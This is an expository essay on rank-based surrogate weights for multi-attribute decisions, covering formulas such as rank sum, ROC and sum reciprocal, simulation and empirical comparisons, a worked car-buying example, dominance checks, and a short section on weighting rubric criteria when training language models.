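Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps. In 1979 Stillwell and Edwards described them as the standard technique in the literature. They correspond to the Borda count in voting, where a candidate gets one point fewer for each place further down a ballot. Llamazares's analysis suggests a better reason for using them, which is that they separate the attributes as clearly as a fixed total allows. If each attribute's weight must exceed the next by at least some gap, and the last weight must be at least as large as that gap, only rank-sum weights meet both conditions when the gap is as large as possible.

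Rank-reciprocal weights give the second attribute half the weight of the first, the third a third of it, and so on. They satisfy every condition in the chain w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 3w₃ ≥ 4w₄ with equality. Rank-order centroid (ROC) weights can also be derived by requiring the gap in weight below rank k to be proportional to 1/k. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) recovers both formulas as special cases of a single method.

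The formulas differ most in where the weights drop fastest. *New method for assigning cardinal weights in multi-criteria decision-making* (Casanovas-Rubio and Vinolas, 2024) compares them by the ratio of each weight to the one above it. With ten attributes, rank-sum weights give the second attribute 90% of the first one's weight, but the last only half of the ninth's. Rank-reciprocal weights reverse these two ratios. ROC weights fall by the smallest proportion in the middle of the ranking and by more at both ends.

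The sum reciprocal adds the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal terms before normalising. Lakmayer and Danielson say it is meant to moderate the extremes of both formulas. Llamazares objects that its inventors never clearly justified mixing two known sets of weights, and the proportions do seem accidental. Because the terms are not normalised before they are added, rank sum makes up 55% of the mixture with four attributes but 65% with ten. Even so, the formula does well in practice. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people gave in real decisions, and the sum reciprocal comes closest on average. An equal-ratio formula with a ratio of 0.716 does about as well. The two produce similar patterns of weights, since with four attributes each sum-reciprocal weight is between 60%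 and 67% of the one above it.

### Formulas that need one more number

Rank-exponent weights raise the rank-sum terms to a power z. Setting z to 0 gives equal weights, setting it to 1 gives rank-sum weights, and larger values concentrate the weight on the top-ranked attributes. Stillwell and Edwards ask the person for the weight of the most important attribute and solve for the z that reproduces it. They also have a simpler version that uses the stated weight only to choose among equal, rank-sum and rank-reciprocal weights.

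Danielson's survey reports that the exponent z was originally between 0 and 1, but Stillwell and Edwards illustrate the formula with z = 1.5. They also apply it to experts' weights for seven attributes of nuclear waste sites, where they print z = 1.62. This must be a misprint, because it would give a top weight of about 0.31, and the top weight they list is 0.267. Their listed weights fit z of about 1.16.

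The buyer is a counterexample to their expectation that a correct top weight ensures a very good approximation. A stated top weight of 0.4 gives z = 1, which produces rank-sum weights and a lead of 5.7 points for car 3. The ROC lead is closer to the true lead of 13.6. The formula gives A1 the correct weight but gives A2 only half of the remaining weight instead of two-thirds.

With equal-ratio weights, each weight is the same fraction s of the one above it. Casanovas-Rubio and Vinolas report that Lootsma and Bots (1999) assumed equal ratios because they had no reason to make one step larger than another, and that they asked the person for the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest. That ratio is hard to judge when it is extreme. With 15 attributes and s = 0.8, it is 0.044, well below the one-ninth that the decision theorist Thomas Saaty took as the limit of what people can compare directly.

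Formulas based on ranks alone fix the top attribute's weight, and that weight falls as the list gets longer. With 16 attributes, it is 12% under rank sum, 21% under ROC and 30% under rank reciprocal. Casanovas-Rubio and Vinolas therefore let the person choose one of three kinds of extra information to provide: the ratio between successive weights, the weight of the top attribute, or the combined weight of a group at the top.

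The choice matters if the person's weights do not fall in equal ratios. For example, the buyer's true weights could give A1 40% of the total, and A1 and A2 together 80%. Using the first figure gives s = 0.69 and puts car 3 ahead by 5.1 points. Using the second gives s = 0.5, weights of 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067, and a lead of 18.2 points.

### How the assumed distribution selects the formula

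ROC weights are the best estimate if all weight vectors that fit the ranking are equally likely. Roberts and Goodwin (2002), in *Weight Approximations in Multi-attribute Decision Models*, argue that this assumption fits only point allocation, in which the person divides a fixed budget, say 100 points, among the attributes. In direct rating, which SMARTS uses, only the top swing has a fixed rating, 100 points, and the analyst then divides each rating by the total. For direct rating, they assume that the lower ratings are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100.

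If the top of two attributes is rated 100 and the other x, the top attribute's weight is 100/(100 + x). Its average over all x from 0 to 100 is ln 2 = 0.693, compared with 0.75 under ROC. Roberts and Goodwin derive the corresponding averages for up to ten attributes and call them rank-order distribution (ROD) weights. For four attributes, these weights are 0.418, 0.299, 0.191 and 0.092, which put car 3 ahead by 7.5 points.

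ROD weights are flatter because normalised ratings cluster around equal weights. Ratings of (50, 50), (80, 80) and every other equal pair up to (100, 100) become (0.5, 0.5). Far fewer ratings produce weights close to (1, 0), because the second rating has to be near zero. With n attributes, the density of the normalised weights is proportional to 1/(largest weight)ⁿ. For four attributes, it is 4⁴ = 256 times as high at equal weights as at a corner, whereas the uniform prior gives both the same density.

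With many attributes, the same assumption leads to weights that approach rank-sum weights. When many independent ratings between 0 and 100 are sorted, they are spaced nearly equally, and their total varies little relative to its size. Dividing each rating by the total therefore gives weights that fall in nearly equal steps. With ten attributes, the top weight is 0.187 under ROD and 0.182 under rank sum, but 0.293 under ROC. ROD weights need long piecewise formulas, so Roberts and Goodwin recommend rank-sum weights as a substitute when there are many attributes.

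Lakmayer and Danielson describe the contrast as a difference in degrees of freedom, with n − 1 in point allocation and n in direct rating. This is a little misleading, because both methods end with weights that sum to one and so have n − 1 free numbers. Normalisation alone does not flatten the weights either. Ratings drawn from an exponential distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, become uniform on the simplex once normalised and so give ROC weights. The choice between ROC and ROD therefore depends on whether people's raw ratings are closer to an exponential distribution or to an even spread up to a maximum.

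Roberts and Goodwin know of no evidence that real weights are uniformly distributed in either sense. They cite experiments by Doyle, Green and Bottomley (1997) in which point allocation and direct rating gave different weight profiles, so people's "true" weights may depend partly on how they are asked for them. They also report Belton and Stewart's argument that ROC weights are too extreme, because when the largest weight is more than about five times the smallest, the least important attribute has almost no influence and an analyst would probably have left it out. Under rank-sum, rank-reciprocal and sum-reciprocal weights, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest equals the number of attributes. Under ROC it is 8.3 with four attributes and 29 with ten.

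Some researchers respond by filtering the simulated weights. Lakmayer and Danielson, for example, use a filter that discards a weight vector if its largest weight exceeds the next by more than 0.2. The ROC weights for four attributes would fail this test, because the two largest differ by 0.25. Such a filter adds another assumption about how unequal weights are, and it favours formulas that produce flatter weights.

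No single formula is right for everyone. If the analyst has weights from earlier decisions of the same sort, the average weight at each rank is a better basis than any of these distributions. Without such data, the comparison with elicited weights supports flatter weights than ROC gives, though ROC weights are better for a person who clearly cares about one attribute above all.

### Ties, unknown orders and bounds

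A ranking with A1 and A2 in one group and A3 and A4 in another can mean two things. The buyer may not know the order within each group, or may consider the attributes in each group equally important.

If A1 and A2 rank above A3 and A4 but the order within each pair is unknown, four full rankings remain possible. They take up equal volumes of the weight space, so the mean weights are the average of the ROC weights over all four. A1 and A2 each get (0.521 + 0.271)/2 = 0.396, and A3 and A4 each get 0.104. With these weights, Car 3 leads by 12.9 points. The same averaging works for any set of orders, as Barron and Barrett note when they extend ROC to partial rankings. If the buyer says only that A1 matters most, A1 gets 0.521 and each of the others gets 0.160.

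If the buyer says that the weights within each group are equal, the feasible set is the line from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to equal weights. Its midpoint gives A1 and A2 0.375 each and the other two 0.125 each, and car 3's lead falls to 9.5 points. The upper group gets less because the calculation treats every point on the line as equally likely. When the order within the groups is unknown, only one weight vector gives the upper group half of the total, but a large region gives it 80%, which raises its average share.

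Stillwell and Edwards handle ties by averaging ranks, so two attributes tied for second and third place both get rank 2.5. For the two groups, ranks of 1.5 and 3.5 give weights of 0.35 and 0.15 under rank sum. Averaging the weights would give the same result, because rank-sum weights are linear in rank. Under the rank-reciprocal formula, averaging the ranks again gives each attribute in the top group 0.35, but averaging the weights gives 0.36.

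Bounds call for the same method, since the analyst can use the mean of whatever feasible set remains. Llamazares gives explicit formulas for several cases. If the buyer ranks the attributes and adds that each has at least a share ε of the weight, the centroid becomes

wᵢ = ε + (1/n − ε) Σ 1/j, with the sum again running from j = i to n.

If every weight must be at least ε, the centroid is a mixture of equal weights, with share nε, and ROC weights. With four attributes and ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.413, 0.263, 0.188 and 0.138. If instead each weight must exceed the next by a minimum gap, and the last must be at least as large as the gap, the centroid is a mixture of ROC and rank-sum weights. With four attributes, a gap of 0.05 gives half of each. The stronger chain w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 3w₃ ≥ 4w₄ puts more weight on the top attribute than ROC does, with a centroid of 0.673, 0.212, 0.085 and 0.030.

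Averaging the corners gives the mean only when the set is a simplex or is symmetric enough. If A1 is limited to at most half the weight, the ranking set has five corners, whose average is (0.417, 0.300, 0.200, 0.083). The true mean under a uniform prior is (0.417, 0.313, 0.188, 0.083). The error is small here, but a program that handles arbitrary bounds should estimate the mean from random draws.

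### Cards and cardinal rankings

In Simos's card procedure, the analyst counts each blank card as a position when spacing the weights. *A multiple criteria methodology for priority based portfolio selection* (2018) describes experts who sorted the criteria into groups of equal importance and then placed blank cards between the groups. After a long discussion, they also proposed a different order for some criteria, which led to a second set of weights.

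Suppose the buyer lays out A4, A3, two blank cards, A2 and A1, which puts the attributes at positions 0, 1, 4 and 5. The cards fix the relative sizes of the gaps but not how far the row sits from zero, so the analyst must also ask how many times as important A1 is as A4. If the answer is 4, the raw weights rise in steps of 0.6 from 1 to 4, which gives 1, 1.6, 3.4 and 4 for A4 to A1. Dividing by their total gives 0.40, 0.34, 0.16 and 0.10 for A1 to A4, close to the true weights, and car 3 leads by 8.9 points. An answer of 10 gives 0.45, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.05 and almost doubles the lead, to 16.1 points. Danielson considers this extra number a major disadvantage, because the method cannot run without it. The revised version by Figueira and Roy changes how the analyst counts the blank cards.

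Cardinal rankings don't need the extra number. Lakmayer and Danielson use a scale with Q positions, where position 1 is the most important, and let the person leave positions empty. They then use each attribute's position in place of its rank in the usual formulas. For the buyer's layout, Q is 6, and A1 to A4 are at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6. The cardinal version of rank sum gives weights proportional to 6, 5, 2 and 1, or 0.429, 0.357, 0.143 and 0.071. The cardinal sum reciprocal gives 0.476, 0.317, 0.127 and 0.079. Car 3 leads by 12.6 points under the first formula and 15.7 under the second, compared with a true lead of 13.6.

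Each formula still uses the extra number, but now supplies it itself. Under cardinal rank sum, the top weight is Q times the smallest if the two stand at the ends of the scale, even if the person would choose a different ratio. The formula also determines what an empty position means. Each step stands for the same difference in weight in cardinal rank sum, and for the same ratio in a cardinal equal-ratio formula. A person who says that A2 is "much more important" than A3 has not chosen between these meanings, so the analyst should show them the resulting weights and ask whether they look right.

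### Fixed numbers for importance labels in rubrics

Developers of language models face the same task when they train a model with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers that a program can't simply check against a known solution. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum of the criterion scores, which is the additive value model. The weights often start as verbal labels. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model is prompted to write the criteria, label each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and give it a weight. Essential criteria cover critical facts or safety checks, and according to the prompt, "omission invalidates the response".

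A fixed number of points per label cannot guarantee that meaning. Suppose an essential criterion is worth 3 points and an optional one 1 point, and a rubric has one essential and four optional criteria. A response that meets only the optional criteria gets 4 of 7 points, while one that meets only the essential criterion gets 3. Making the essential criterion worth 10 points still fails when a rubric has more than ten optional criteria. ROC weights do not solve the problem either. With one attribute ranked above four unordered ones, the top attribute gets 0.457 and the other four together get 0.543. The labels order individual criteria, but "omission invalidates" requires the essential criterion to outweigh all the optional ones combined.

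A veto expresses such a condition directly. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, normalises the importance weights over each example's positive criteria, so a response can earn partial credit. A confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the rubric and the final answer.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, criticise fixed points for a different reason. During training, the algorithm compares several responses to the same prompt, and fixed points do not reflect how well a criterion separates them. If all the responses meet a criterion, its points raise every reward equally and do not help identify the better response. The criterion is then like an attribute whose range is zero among the available options. Their method adapts statistics used to analyse exam questions and treats each verdict as evidence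 about one underlying quality. With a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, it scored on average 1.7 points higher than group relative policy optimization, a common training method, across four sets of tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on hard criteria in medicine and science.

The gain depends on the assumption that all criteria in a rubric reflect the same quality. It also changes the weights from a measure of how much the designer cares about each criterion to a measure of how much its verdict reveals about the response. A designer might care most about a safety check, but if the check has little to do with how good an answer is otherwise, its verdict would provide little information about the shared quality and so could have little effect on the reward.

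## How often rank-based weights pick the right option

Every formula that uses the buyer's ranking picks car 3, the best car under the true weights, while equal weights pick car 2. But in the 1970s several psychologists argued that equal weights are usually good enough, which would make asking for a ranking pointless. Researchers have since tested the formulas on millions of simulated decisions and, less often, against weights people gave in real decisions.

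### The case for equal weights

Stillwell and Edwards trace the argument to Dawes and Corrigan, who in 1974 studied graduate admissions, psychiatric diagnosis and an abstract decision task. In all three, scores with equal or even random weights came close to scores with the optimal weights. A year later, Einhorn and Hogarth calculated the lowest possible correlation between equal-weight and regression scores, and found it high in most applied situations. They also pointed out that regression weights contain sampling error, which can even reverse the true order of two variables. Equal weights have no sampling error because they are not estimated from data.

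Wainer turned the argument into an "equal weights theorem" in 1976, with two conditions. All attributes must point in the same direction, which rescaling can ensure, and they must correlate positively with one another. The second condition matters more. Suppose that all n attributes have the same variance and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. If the true weights sum to one, the correlation between equal-weight scores and true scores is

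r = √[(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) / (ρ + (1 − ρ)Σwᵢ²)].

For the buyer's weights, Σwᵢ² is 0.34, so the correlation is 0.97 if ρ is 0.5, 0.86 if the attributes are uncorrelated and 0.69 if ρ is −0.2. It approaches zero as ρ approaches −1/3, the lowest value possible for four attributes, because equal weights then give all options nearly the same score.

### Dominated options and negative correlations

Stillwell and Edwards reply that the second condition suits prediction but almost never holds for a choice. Someone who wants a single option can first drop every option that another one beats on all attributes. Among the options that remain, one that is strong on one attribute tends to be weak on another. For the eight original cars, correlations between attributes range from 0.06 to 0.57. For the four cars that remain, attribute A2 has a correlation of −0.89 with A3 and −0.62 with A4.

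They report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver, which used 1,000 options with five attributes and true weights proportional to 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Equal-weight scores had a correlation of 0.752 with the true scores over all 1,000 options, but only 0.514 over the 100 undominated ones. Weights proportional to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 have the right order but are much too flat, yet their scores had correlations of 0.970 over all options and 0.959 over the undominated ones. Among the undominated options, nine of the ten correlations between attributes were negative. If every pair of attributes had a correlation of −0.17, the equal-variance model above would give 0.51 for equal weights and 0.96 for the ordered ones, almost exactly Seaver's results for the undominated options.

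Dropping dominated options does not make the choice harder. A dominated option cannot win under positive weights, so removing it changes neither the winner under the true weights nor the winner under equal weights. The correlation over all 1,000 options was high partly because equal weights correctly ranked hundreds of poor options below the good ones, which does not help anyone choose among the good ones.

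Even a high correlation among the undominated options does not guarantee a good choice. For the four cars, the equal-weight and true totals have a correlation of 0.90, yet equal weights pick car 2, worth 65.1 points to the buyer, over car 3, worth 78.7. The loss is 13.6 points, or 17.3% of the best car's value. That percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. The loss is 32% of the gap between the best and worst of the four cars.

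McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, estimates how negative such correlations are likely to be and derives the expected loss from using incorrect weights. An analyst can use these results to work out how accurate the weights need to be for a particular decision. The argument for equal weights still partly holds when an organisation selects many options at once. A department that admits seven of eight qualified applicants only needs to identify the weakest one, so mistakes about the order of the others do not change who is admitted.

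### Three real decisions

Stillwell and Edwards also reanalysed three decisions for which people had given full numerical weights. Members of the Los Angeles school board had weighted a tree of objectives with 144 branches at its lowest level, and Edwards used the tree to evaluate seven desegregation plans. Ten nuclear specialists had weighted seven attributes of six hypothetical waste sites. An automobile club had compared 31 undominated cars on 11 attributes.

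The table shows Kendall's tau, the share of option pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the formula and the full weights rank the options identically.

| Decision | Equal weights | Rank sum | Rank reciprocal | Rank exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desegregation plans, 1978–79 | 0.691 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Waste sites | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.333 | 0.733 |
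| Cars | 0.588 | 0.632 | 0.788 | 0.600 |

They conclude that rank weights were superior to equal weights throughout, but the results for the waste sites contradict this. Rank-reciprocal weights reversed 5 of the 15 pairs of sites, while equal weights reversed only 2. The specialists gave their two most important attributes almost the same weight, 0.267 and 0.246, whereas the rank-reciprocal formula gives them 0.386 and 0.193. The same formula did best for the cars, where rank-sum weights were too close to equal. For the desegregation plans, the same plan came out best under every set of weights, including equal weights.

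In the two cases with a single list of attributes, Stillwell and Edwards's rule, which chooses the formula by the top attribute's weight, gave the scores that correlated best with the full analysis. When they applied the rule separately to each branch of the desegregation tree, the scores correlated at 0.996 with those from more than 150 elicited weights. However, they took the top weights from the full analysis, so the test assumed that people can state the top weight correctly.

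### How the simulations work

Three decisions are too few to compare formulas, and since Barron and Barrett in 1996 most researchers have used simulated decisions instead. Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random weight vector and treat it as the person's true weights.
2. Keep only the order of these weights and compute surrogate weights from it.
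3. Draw random scores for every option on every attribute.
4. Find the best option under the true weights and under the surrogate weights, and record a hit if they are the same.

The hit rate is the share of simulated decisions in which the rank-based weights pick the same option as the true weights. Barron and Barrett drew their true weights uniformly from the simplex, the set of all nonnegative weights that sum to one. Rank-order centroid (ROC) weights had the highest hit rate, followed by rank-reciprocal and then rank-sum weights.

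Danielson and Ekenberg repeated the exercise with 3 to 12 attributes and 3 to 15 options, simulating two million decisions in total. With uniform weights, ROC picked the right option in 90.2% of decisions with three attributes and three options, and in 83.4% of those with twelve of each. Extra options make the task harder. With three attributes and 15 options, ROC was right 79.1% of the time, while a random choice would be right only 7% of the time.

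Picking the best option from a real shortlist may be harder still. When 15 options have independent random scores on three attributes, only about 6.3 of them are undominated on average, and the rest can never rank first. If all 15 cars on a shortlist have survived a dominance check, the hit rate is probably below 79%.

Roberts and Goodwin changed the first step by drawing the true weights from their model of direct rating, so the weights were normalised ratings. Danielson and Ekenberg report that rank-sum weights then came first, ROC second and rank reciprocal third. They obtained the same order when they drew all the ratings at random instead of fixing the highest at 100. The two procedures are equivalent because the normalised weights depend only on the ratio of each rating to the highest one.

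Lakmayer and Danielson give the most precise comparison. They simulated a million decisions for each cell below, with as many options as attributes.

| Attributes and options | ROC, uniform weights | Rank sum, uniform weights | Sum reciprocal, uniform weights | ROC, normalised ratings | Rank sum, normalised ratings | Sum reciprocal, normalised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.3% | 88.3% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
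| 6 | 84.8% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 79.9% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| 9 | 83.7% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 76.2% | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| 12 | 83.4% | 73.1% | 80.4% | 73.6% | 87.7% | 81.8% |

### Why the assumed weights decide the winner

With twelve attributes, ROC leads rank sum by 10 points under uniform weights and trails it by 14 under normalised ratings. Both results follow from how the researchers drew the true weights, because ROC matches the average of the uniform weights, and rank sum nearly matches the average of the normalised ratings when there are many attributes. Barron and Barrett's result is correct for uniform weights, but it gives no reason to think that people's weights are uniform.

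Hit rates depend on the assumed distribution, and larger simulations cannot fix this. When Lakmayer and Danielson repeated each simulation with ten random seeds, the hit rates typically varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points, far less than they varied between distributions.

The accuracy of cruder rules also depends on how the weights are generated. Lakmayer and Danielson tested a formula that puts all the weight on the top attribute, using a variant of the simulation whose figures are not directly comparable with the table. With three attributes and three options, this formula picked the right option in 86.8% of decisions when the weights came from the uniform generator and 77.7% when they came from ratings. Equal weights did better with ratings, at 71.7% compared with 65.7% under the uniform generator. With nine attributes and nine options, the two rules were almost level under the uniform generator,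 at 45.6% for the top attribute alone and 47.0% for equal weights, but equal weights led by 28 percentage points with ratings.

Sum-reciprocal weights never come first in the table, but they never do badly. With twelve attributes, the lower of their hit rates under the two distributions is 80.4%, compared with 73.6% for ROC and 73.1% for rank sum. They also have the highest average at every problem size when Lakmayer and Danielson mix the two distributions in different proportions, though with three attributes the lead is less than half a percentage point. They are therefore a sensible choice for an analyst who has no idea which distribution is closer to the truth.

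The evidence for sum reciprocal has a milder version of the same circularity. Danielson and Ekenberg proposed it in 2014 by adding a formula they consider suited to normalised ratings to one they consider suited to uniform weights, then tested it on mixtures of those two distributions. Lakmayer, Danielson and Ekenberg (2023), in *Aspects of Ranking Algorithms in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, also favour it. Chergui and Jiménez-Martín (2024), in *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses*, list 31 comparisons of weighting methods, of which 21 rely entirely on simulation. Eight of the studies that use simulation include sum reciprocal, and Danielson or his co-authors ran six of those. The results are easy to reproduce, so there is no particular reason to doubt them, but the six studies share one set of assumptions and should not count as independent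 confirmations. Danielson writes in his survey that the literature does not yet recommend any single formula for a plain ranking.

### What a wrong choice costs

The hit rate counts all misses equally, even if the chosen option is almost as good as the best one. Barron and Barrett, as well as Roberts and Goodwin, therefore also measured the average value lost. Danielson and Ekenberg set this measure aside because it correlates strongly with the hit rate. That may be reason enough when the aim is to rank formulas, but a buyer also needs to know how much value a wrong choice is likely to lose.

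The four cars allow an exact calculation. Car 3 leads car 2 by 52 and 30 points at the first two corners of the ranking set and trails it by 3.7 and 11 points at the last two. Cars 7 and 8 are always behind car 3. The true weights are a mixture of the four corners, so car 2 is the better choice only if the last two corners make up enough of that mixture. If the weights are uniformly distributed over the ranking set, this happens 6.7% of the time.

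| Assumed true weights | Car 3 is the right choice | Expected regret from choosing car 3 | Expected regret from choosing car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 93.3% | 0.2 points | 17.0 points |
| Normalised ratings | 75.0% | 0.9 points | 8.4 points |

The second assumption raises the risk of a wrong choice from 6.7% to 25% because it makes nearly equal weights much more common. But when car 2 is better, choosing car 3 loses only about three points on average under either assumption, since the two scores are usually close. Car 2, which scores highest with equal weights, is a much worse choice under both assumptions. The buyer can therefore choose car 3 without deciding which assumption is right.

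### Weights from real decisions

In *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, Roger Burk and Richard Nehring used a large sample of elicited weights instead of assuming a distribution. They measured how far each formula's weights were from the elicited ones using Euclidean distance, mean absolute deviation, maximum absolute deviation, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the weights as if they were probabilities.

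Sum reciprocal did best on all four measures, though the equal-ratio formula with a ratio of 0.716 matched it on three. Rank sum generally came next. ROC did relatively poorly, despite its good results in simulations. This is better evidence for sum reciprocal than the simulations, because it didn't involve the formula's inventors or their assumptions about weights. The equal-ratio result calls for more caution, because a value as specific as 0.716 looks fitted to data. If it was fitted to the same sample, that explains some of its success.

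The comparison concerns the weights themselves rather than the choices that follow from them, and for the buyer these two tests rank the methods differently. Rank-sum weights are closest to the true weights, with a Euclidean distance of 0.14, followed by sum reciprocal at 0.16 and ROC at 0.19. The order reverses for the size of car 3's lead, where ROC is off by 3.2 points, sum reciprocal by 5.2 and rank sum by 7.9. ROC's errors happen to cancel out for these cars. It gives too much weight to A1, where car 3 is far ahead, and too little to A2, where its lead is small. With another set of cars, the same errors could lead to a wrong choice.

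Elicited weights are also an imperfect standard, because they depend partly on how the analyst asks for them. Stillwell and Edwards defend their use by citing studies in which people judged cases described by several cues. Cook and Stewart, for example, asked people to evaluate profiles of graduate students. Several ways of asking for weights gave roughly equivalent results, and the stated weights matched those inferred from the judgements fairly closely. In two other studies, experimenters trained people to use a particular set of weights and then asked them to describe it. The participants' descriptions predicted their judgements almost as well as a regression did. These findings suggest that people can report weights they already use, though someone buying a first car may not have settled weights to report.

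### Errors in rankings and ratings

The simulations described so far assume that the person gives the true ranking. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* (Jia, Fischer and Dyer, 1998) instead simulates people whose judgements are right on average but contain random error. It compares equal weights, ROC weights, rank-sum weights and weights based on ratio judgements, such as "A1 matters four times as much as A3".

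Ratio judgements led to better decisions than rankings when the errors in the ratios were small or moderate, and to equally good decisions when the errors were large. Both were substantially better than equal weights in every case. Large errors probably remove the advantage because the stated ratios then contain little reliable information beyond the order. Jia, Fischer and Dyer conclude that ratio judgements are usually worth the extra time, and that rankings are a good substitute when ratio judgements are not worth it. They also found that ROC did better than rank sum, though this result may again depend on how they drew the true weights.

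On a scale where the top attribute gets 100, the buyer's correct ratings are 100, 100, 25 and 25. If only one rating is wrong, car 2 overtakes car 3 only when the buyer rates A1 below 35 or A3 above 73. No error in A2 or A4 alone could change the choice.

Ranking errors matter more under some formulas than others. The buyer values A1 and A2 equally and could easily rank A2 first. Car 3 would still win, by 5.8 points with ROC weights and 1.3 with rank-sum weights. The buyer is less likely to swap A2 and A3, since A2 has four times the weight of A3. With that swap, car 3 would still lead by 7 points with ROC weights, but car 2 would win by 2.2 with rank-sum weights.

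The nuclear specialists gave their weights twice, which provides some evidence of how large real errors are. The correlation between a specialist's two sets of weights averaged 0.93, and the lowest was 0.65. Correlations between different specialists averaged only 0.39 and ranged from −0.27 to 0.97. Each specialist was fairly consistent, though this may partly be because they remembered their first answers. For that group, deciding whose weights to use would have mattered more than reducing random error.

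### What strength of preference adds

Answers such as "A1 is slightly more important than A2, and A2 is much more important than A3" give more information than a ranking but less than a full set of ratios. Danielson and Ekenberg offer four verbal levels, from "equally important" to "much more important", and use the cardinal formulas to turn them into weights. The table shows the hit rates for sum reciprocal.

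| Attributes and options | Ranks only, uniform weights | With strengths, uniform weights | Ranks only, normalised ratings | With strengths, normalised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.3% | 93.8% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 83.1% | 88.5% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| 9 | 81.2% | 85.2% | 83.0% | 85.9% |
| 12 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 83.9% |

Adding strengths to the ranking raises the hit rate of sum reciprocal by 2 to 5 percentage points, with the smallest gain at twelve attributes. Averaged over both distributions, sum reciprocal with strengths has a hit rate of 86.9%, compared with 86.2% for Simos's original card procedure and 86.1% for the cardinal version of rank sum.

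Danielson and Ekenberg nevertheless declare their own formula, cardinal sum reciprocal, the clear winner, because they subtract a penalty for the difference between a method's results under the two distributions. The penalty is 1.0 points for cardinal sum reciprocal and 7.9 for Simos's procedure. This is a questionable way to measure reliability, since it also penalises a method for doing unusually well under one distribution. Comparing each method's worse result is more natural, and it still favours their formula. With twelve attributes and twelve options, the lower hit rate is 82.5% for cardinal sum reciprocal and 75.9% for Simos's original card procedure.

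In the later simulations by Lakmayer and Danielson, adding strengths sometimes made the choices worse. With twelve attributes and normalised ratings, strengths lowered the hit rate of sum reciprocal from 82.7% to 79.7% and that of rank reciprocal from 65.5% to 47.4%, but raised that of rank sum from 87.1% to 93.0%. The strengths were the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from how each formula converts a gap into weights. Under rank reciprocal, moving the second attribute from position 2 to position 3 cuts its weight from a half to a third of the top attribute's, while a gap near the bottom of the scale changes the weights very little. The equal steps of rank sum fit normalised ratings much better.

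These gains also assume that people judge strengths perfectly. In Lakmayer and Danielson's simulation, the computer draws more weights than there are attributes, sorts them, keeps some and records their exact positions in the full list. A real buyer who says "much more important" gives a rougher answer, and two buyers may mean different things by it. Jia, Fischer and Dyer's results for ratio judgements suggest that such errors would reduce the advantage over a plain ranking, and large ones could remove it.

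## Dominance checks when only an order or bounds are known

Surrogate weights always produce a winner, even if other weights that fit the buyer's ranking would favour a different car. With a dominance check, the analyst compares two options under every weight vector in the feasible weight set. The result does not depend on how people's weights are distributed, but the check is inconclusive for some pairs.

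### Dominance as a linear program

Let dᵢ be option a's score on attribute i minus option b's. The analyst finds the smallest possible lead of a over b:

minimise w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ over all w in the feasible weight set.

If the minimum is positive, a dominates b. If it is zero, a is never behind, and it dominates b unless the two tie under every feasible weight vector. If it is negative, some feasible weights put b ahead. The analyst then swaps the two options and solves the program again. If that minimum is also negative, the answers so far do not determine which option is better. Comparing four cars takes 12 programs, one for each ordered pair.

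The lead of a over b is linear in the weights, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of allowed weights. When the buyer has stated only the direction of each attribute, each corner puts all the weight on a single attribute, so to dominate b, a must score at least as high on every attribute. This is simple dominance, the check that reduced the original eight cars to four.

Each further answer shrinks the set, so the minimum cannot fall. A dominated option therefore stays eliminated, and the analyst can stop asking questions as soon as one option remains. If the buyer withdraws an answer, though, the analyst has to bring back any option eliminated only because of that answer.

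### The running-total test for a full ranking

With a full ranking, the analyst can check dominance by hand by listing the attributes from most to least important and computing running totals of the score differences, Dₖ = d₁ + … + dₖ. Option a dominates b if no total is negative and at least one is positive. This is called cumulative dominance. Carrasco and Baucells (2008), in *Tight Upper Bounds for the Expected Loss of Lexicographic Heuristics*, credit the result to Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), whose *Ranking with Partial Information* gives conditions for ordering pairs of options and applies them to materials for containing nuclear waste.

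The proof rewrites the lead in terms of the running totals:

w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Dₙ₋₁ + wₙDₙ.

The two sides are equal because dᵢ appears in every total from Dᵢ onwards, and the multipliers of those totals add up to wᵢ. Under the ranking, no multiplier is negative, so if no total is negative, the lead can't be either. Conversely, if some Dₖ is negative, equal weights of 1/k on the first k attributes fit the ranking and give a negative lead of Dₖ/k. The test therefore finds every case of dominance, and the smallest possible lead is the smallest of D₁, D₂/2, …, Dₙ/n.

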